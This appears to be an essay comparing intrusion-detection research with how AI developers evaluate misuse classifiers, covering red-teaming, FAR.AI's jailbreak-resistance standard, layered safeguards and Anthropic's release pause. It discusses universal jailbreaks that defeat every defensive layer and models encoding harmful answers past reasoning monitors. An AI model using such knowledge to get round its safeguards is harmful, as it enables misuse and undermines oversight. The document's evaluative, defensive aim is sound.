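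Mediated access could work well for chat logs in principle. A university group could send its classifier to an AI company, which would run it on 100,000 random conversations and return the number flagged at each threshold. This would show whether a threshold chosen on curated prompts still works on that company's traffic, and no conversation would leave the company. Running the same classifier at two companies would also meet the request for testing at several sites.

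Few arrangements from 2025 and 2026 come close. The nearest is probably Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who go to the company to run experiments. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. Amodei writes that a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry. Embedded evaluators could check a developer's tests, which would address the lack of independent scrutiny. However, access to models doesn't necessarily include users' conversations, which an evaluator would need to check a false-positive rate measured on production traffic.

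### Understanding a detector and trying to break it

Sommer and Paxson cared more about why a detector got its score than about the score itself. They wanted researchers to examine what the detector caught, what it missed and what set off its false alarms. They also wanted researchers to give the detector to network operators, whose willingness to use it would be the most convincing test.

In one such examination, Arp and colleagues trained DREBIN's method on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five features that most strongly marked an app as benign was Google Play's web address, so the classifier had partly learned which store an app came from.

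AI developers mostly offer a different kind of evidence, such as the hours that red-teamers spent without finding a universal jailbreak or the effort it took to find one. This addresses adaptive attackers, whom the 2010 paper covered rather lightly, but it doesn't show why the attacks failed. A classifier that recognised the dangerous subject itself may well block it in a new disguise, while one that recognised only the disguises already tried may not. Red-teaming can distinguish these cases only if someone happens to try the right attack, whereas inspecting the classifier might reveal directly what it recognises.

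Inspection has limits too, because an attacker may find a weakness that the researcher didn't look for. Tools that explain a model's decisions are also imperfect. When Fomin deleted the most suspicious features from a jailbreak probe, for example, the probe's performance on unseen datasets barely changed. Ideally, a developer would use inspection to find shortcuts and red-teaming to find weaknesses that the inspection missed.

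Some evidence from AI companies is operational in Sommer and Paxson's sense. Shadow deployment measures false alarms on live traffic, and Anthropic's self-assessment system has found misuse that other methods missed. The company that builds a classifier also runs it, so the company quickly learns whether its staff find the alerts useful. Users whose legitimate requests the classifier blocks have much less influence over its design.

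Network operators usually have to judge detectors that someone else built. *SoK: Pragmatic Assessment of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Apruzzese et al., 2023) traces practitioners' scepticism to papers that mainly try to outperform earlier work and neglect practical matters such as hardware. It proposes a "pragmatic assessment" to test whether a method that scores well is also worth deploying, though a method that runs well on an operator's hardware may still fail against a new attack. AI developers have a strong reason to make such assessments because they pay for the computing. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues reported how much computing their classifiers used, along with refusal rates and red-teaming results.

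### A floor for safeguards

Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, models must at least resist jailbreaks that have already failed against other developers' models. Timm and colleagues published version 1.0 with the leaderboard results in July 2026. A model falls short if people can reliably use known or easily found versions of the listed jailbreaks to get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but developers have little excuse for falling short, because others have already described and deployed the defences their models lack.

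The requests in the test partly correct a fault in older benchmarks, where the wording of a request often reveals the user's purpose. Half of the 360 requests are plainly harmful, and the other half state no harmful intent but are dangerous because of their technical content. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain, so even one that succeeded on all 36 plainly harmful requests also had to succeed on at least 18 of the 36 technical ones.

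Two outside experts rated each technical request, and the team revised those that failed any criterion. The experts partly disagreed about the requests on chemistry and explosives, where more of the material has legitimate uses. The labelling problem therefore remains in those subjects, though the high cut-off limits how much a few doubtful requests can affect the result.

The test can also find weak areas with fairly few resources. An expert's attacks succeeded most often in the same domains and models where random combinations did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Results by domain can also reveal uneven progress. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains it found about as many or more in Grok 4.5.

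The standard leaves out adaptive attacks and sets no limit on false alarms. The tests used direct chat requests, so they don't cover an agent that works through a long task with tools. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could generate millions of such attacks to help build safeguards. This would make the standard easier to meet, but passing the test would then be weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as techniques change.

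### Signatures and layers

Network operators largely responded to the weakness of anomaly detection by continuing to use signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. A Snort rule, for example, can flag a web request that mentions a server's password file. An analyst can read the rule and understand why the alert appeared, which largely closes the semantic gap. But a signature usually misses an attack nobody has described. Signatures also need readable traffic, and Rimmer and colleagues argue that encryption, privacy concerns and high data volumes are making it increasingly impractical to inspect packet contents.

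A chat service has to read a user's messages to answer them, so encryption doesn't hide the text from its classifiers. The service's developer also controls the whole system and can update the classifier for every user at once. These differences may help explain why AI developers rely on learned classifiers more than network operators do.

They usually deploy several layers of defence. Timm and colleagues recommend filters on requests and answers, probes on the guarded model's activations, and monitoring of its intermediate reasoning, which may reveal a harmful answer that the model later encodes. They also recommend training the model to put its developer's instructions above a user's. If any of $n$ layers can block a request and their mistakes are independent, the share of attacks that gets through is

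$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\mathrm{TPR}_i)$$

Two layers that each catch 90% of attacks would together miss 1% if they failed independently, but 10% if they missed the same attacks, which is no better than one layer alone. A universal jailbreak makes every layer fail together, so a developer has to test the whole system against attacks designed for it. False alarms can also add up across layers. Two layers that each flag a different 0.5% of benign traffic would together block 1%.

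Regular updates address stale training data. Timm and colleagues link the best results in their test to more than a year of repeated improvement, starting when Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. But each update changes the system, so earlier red-teaming becomes weaker evidence about the version in use. Retraining a classifier on a newly reported jailbreak may also be much like adding one more signature to an intrusion detector.

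### Holding back the model

AI developers can also withhold a model from the public if its classifier is poor, whereas network operators have to keep the network running even with a poor intrusion detector. In November, for example, Anthropic paused general releases, planning to resume them once it had improved its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

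Johnson's article conflates the release pause with a delay in training the next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for the delay, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Only the release pause depended on the classifiers.

Fable 5 had resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test four months earlier, but a detection rate acceptable for one model may be too low for a more capable one.

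Amodei's statement, as Johnson quotes it, doesn't give the required standard or the measurement that fell short. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the classifiers missed known attacks, failed against adaptive ones or blocked too many legitimate requests. The pause prevents the public from misusing the unreleased models, but attackers can still use models that are already available. When Anthropic resumes releases, it could make that decision much easier to assess by publishing the measurement that improved and the traffic and attacks used to obtain it.
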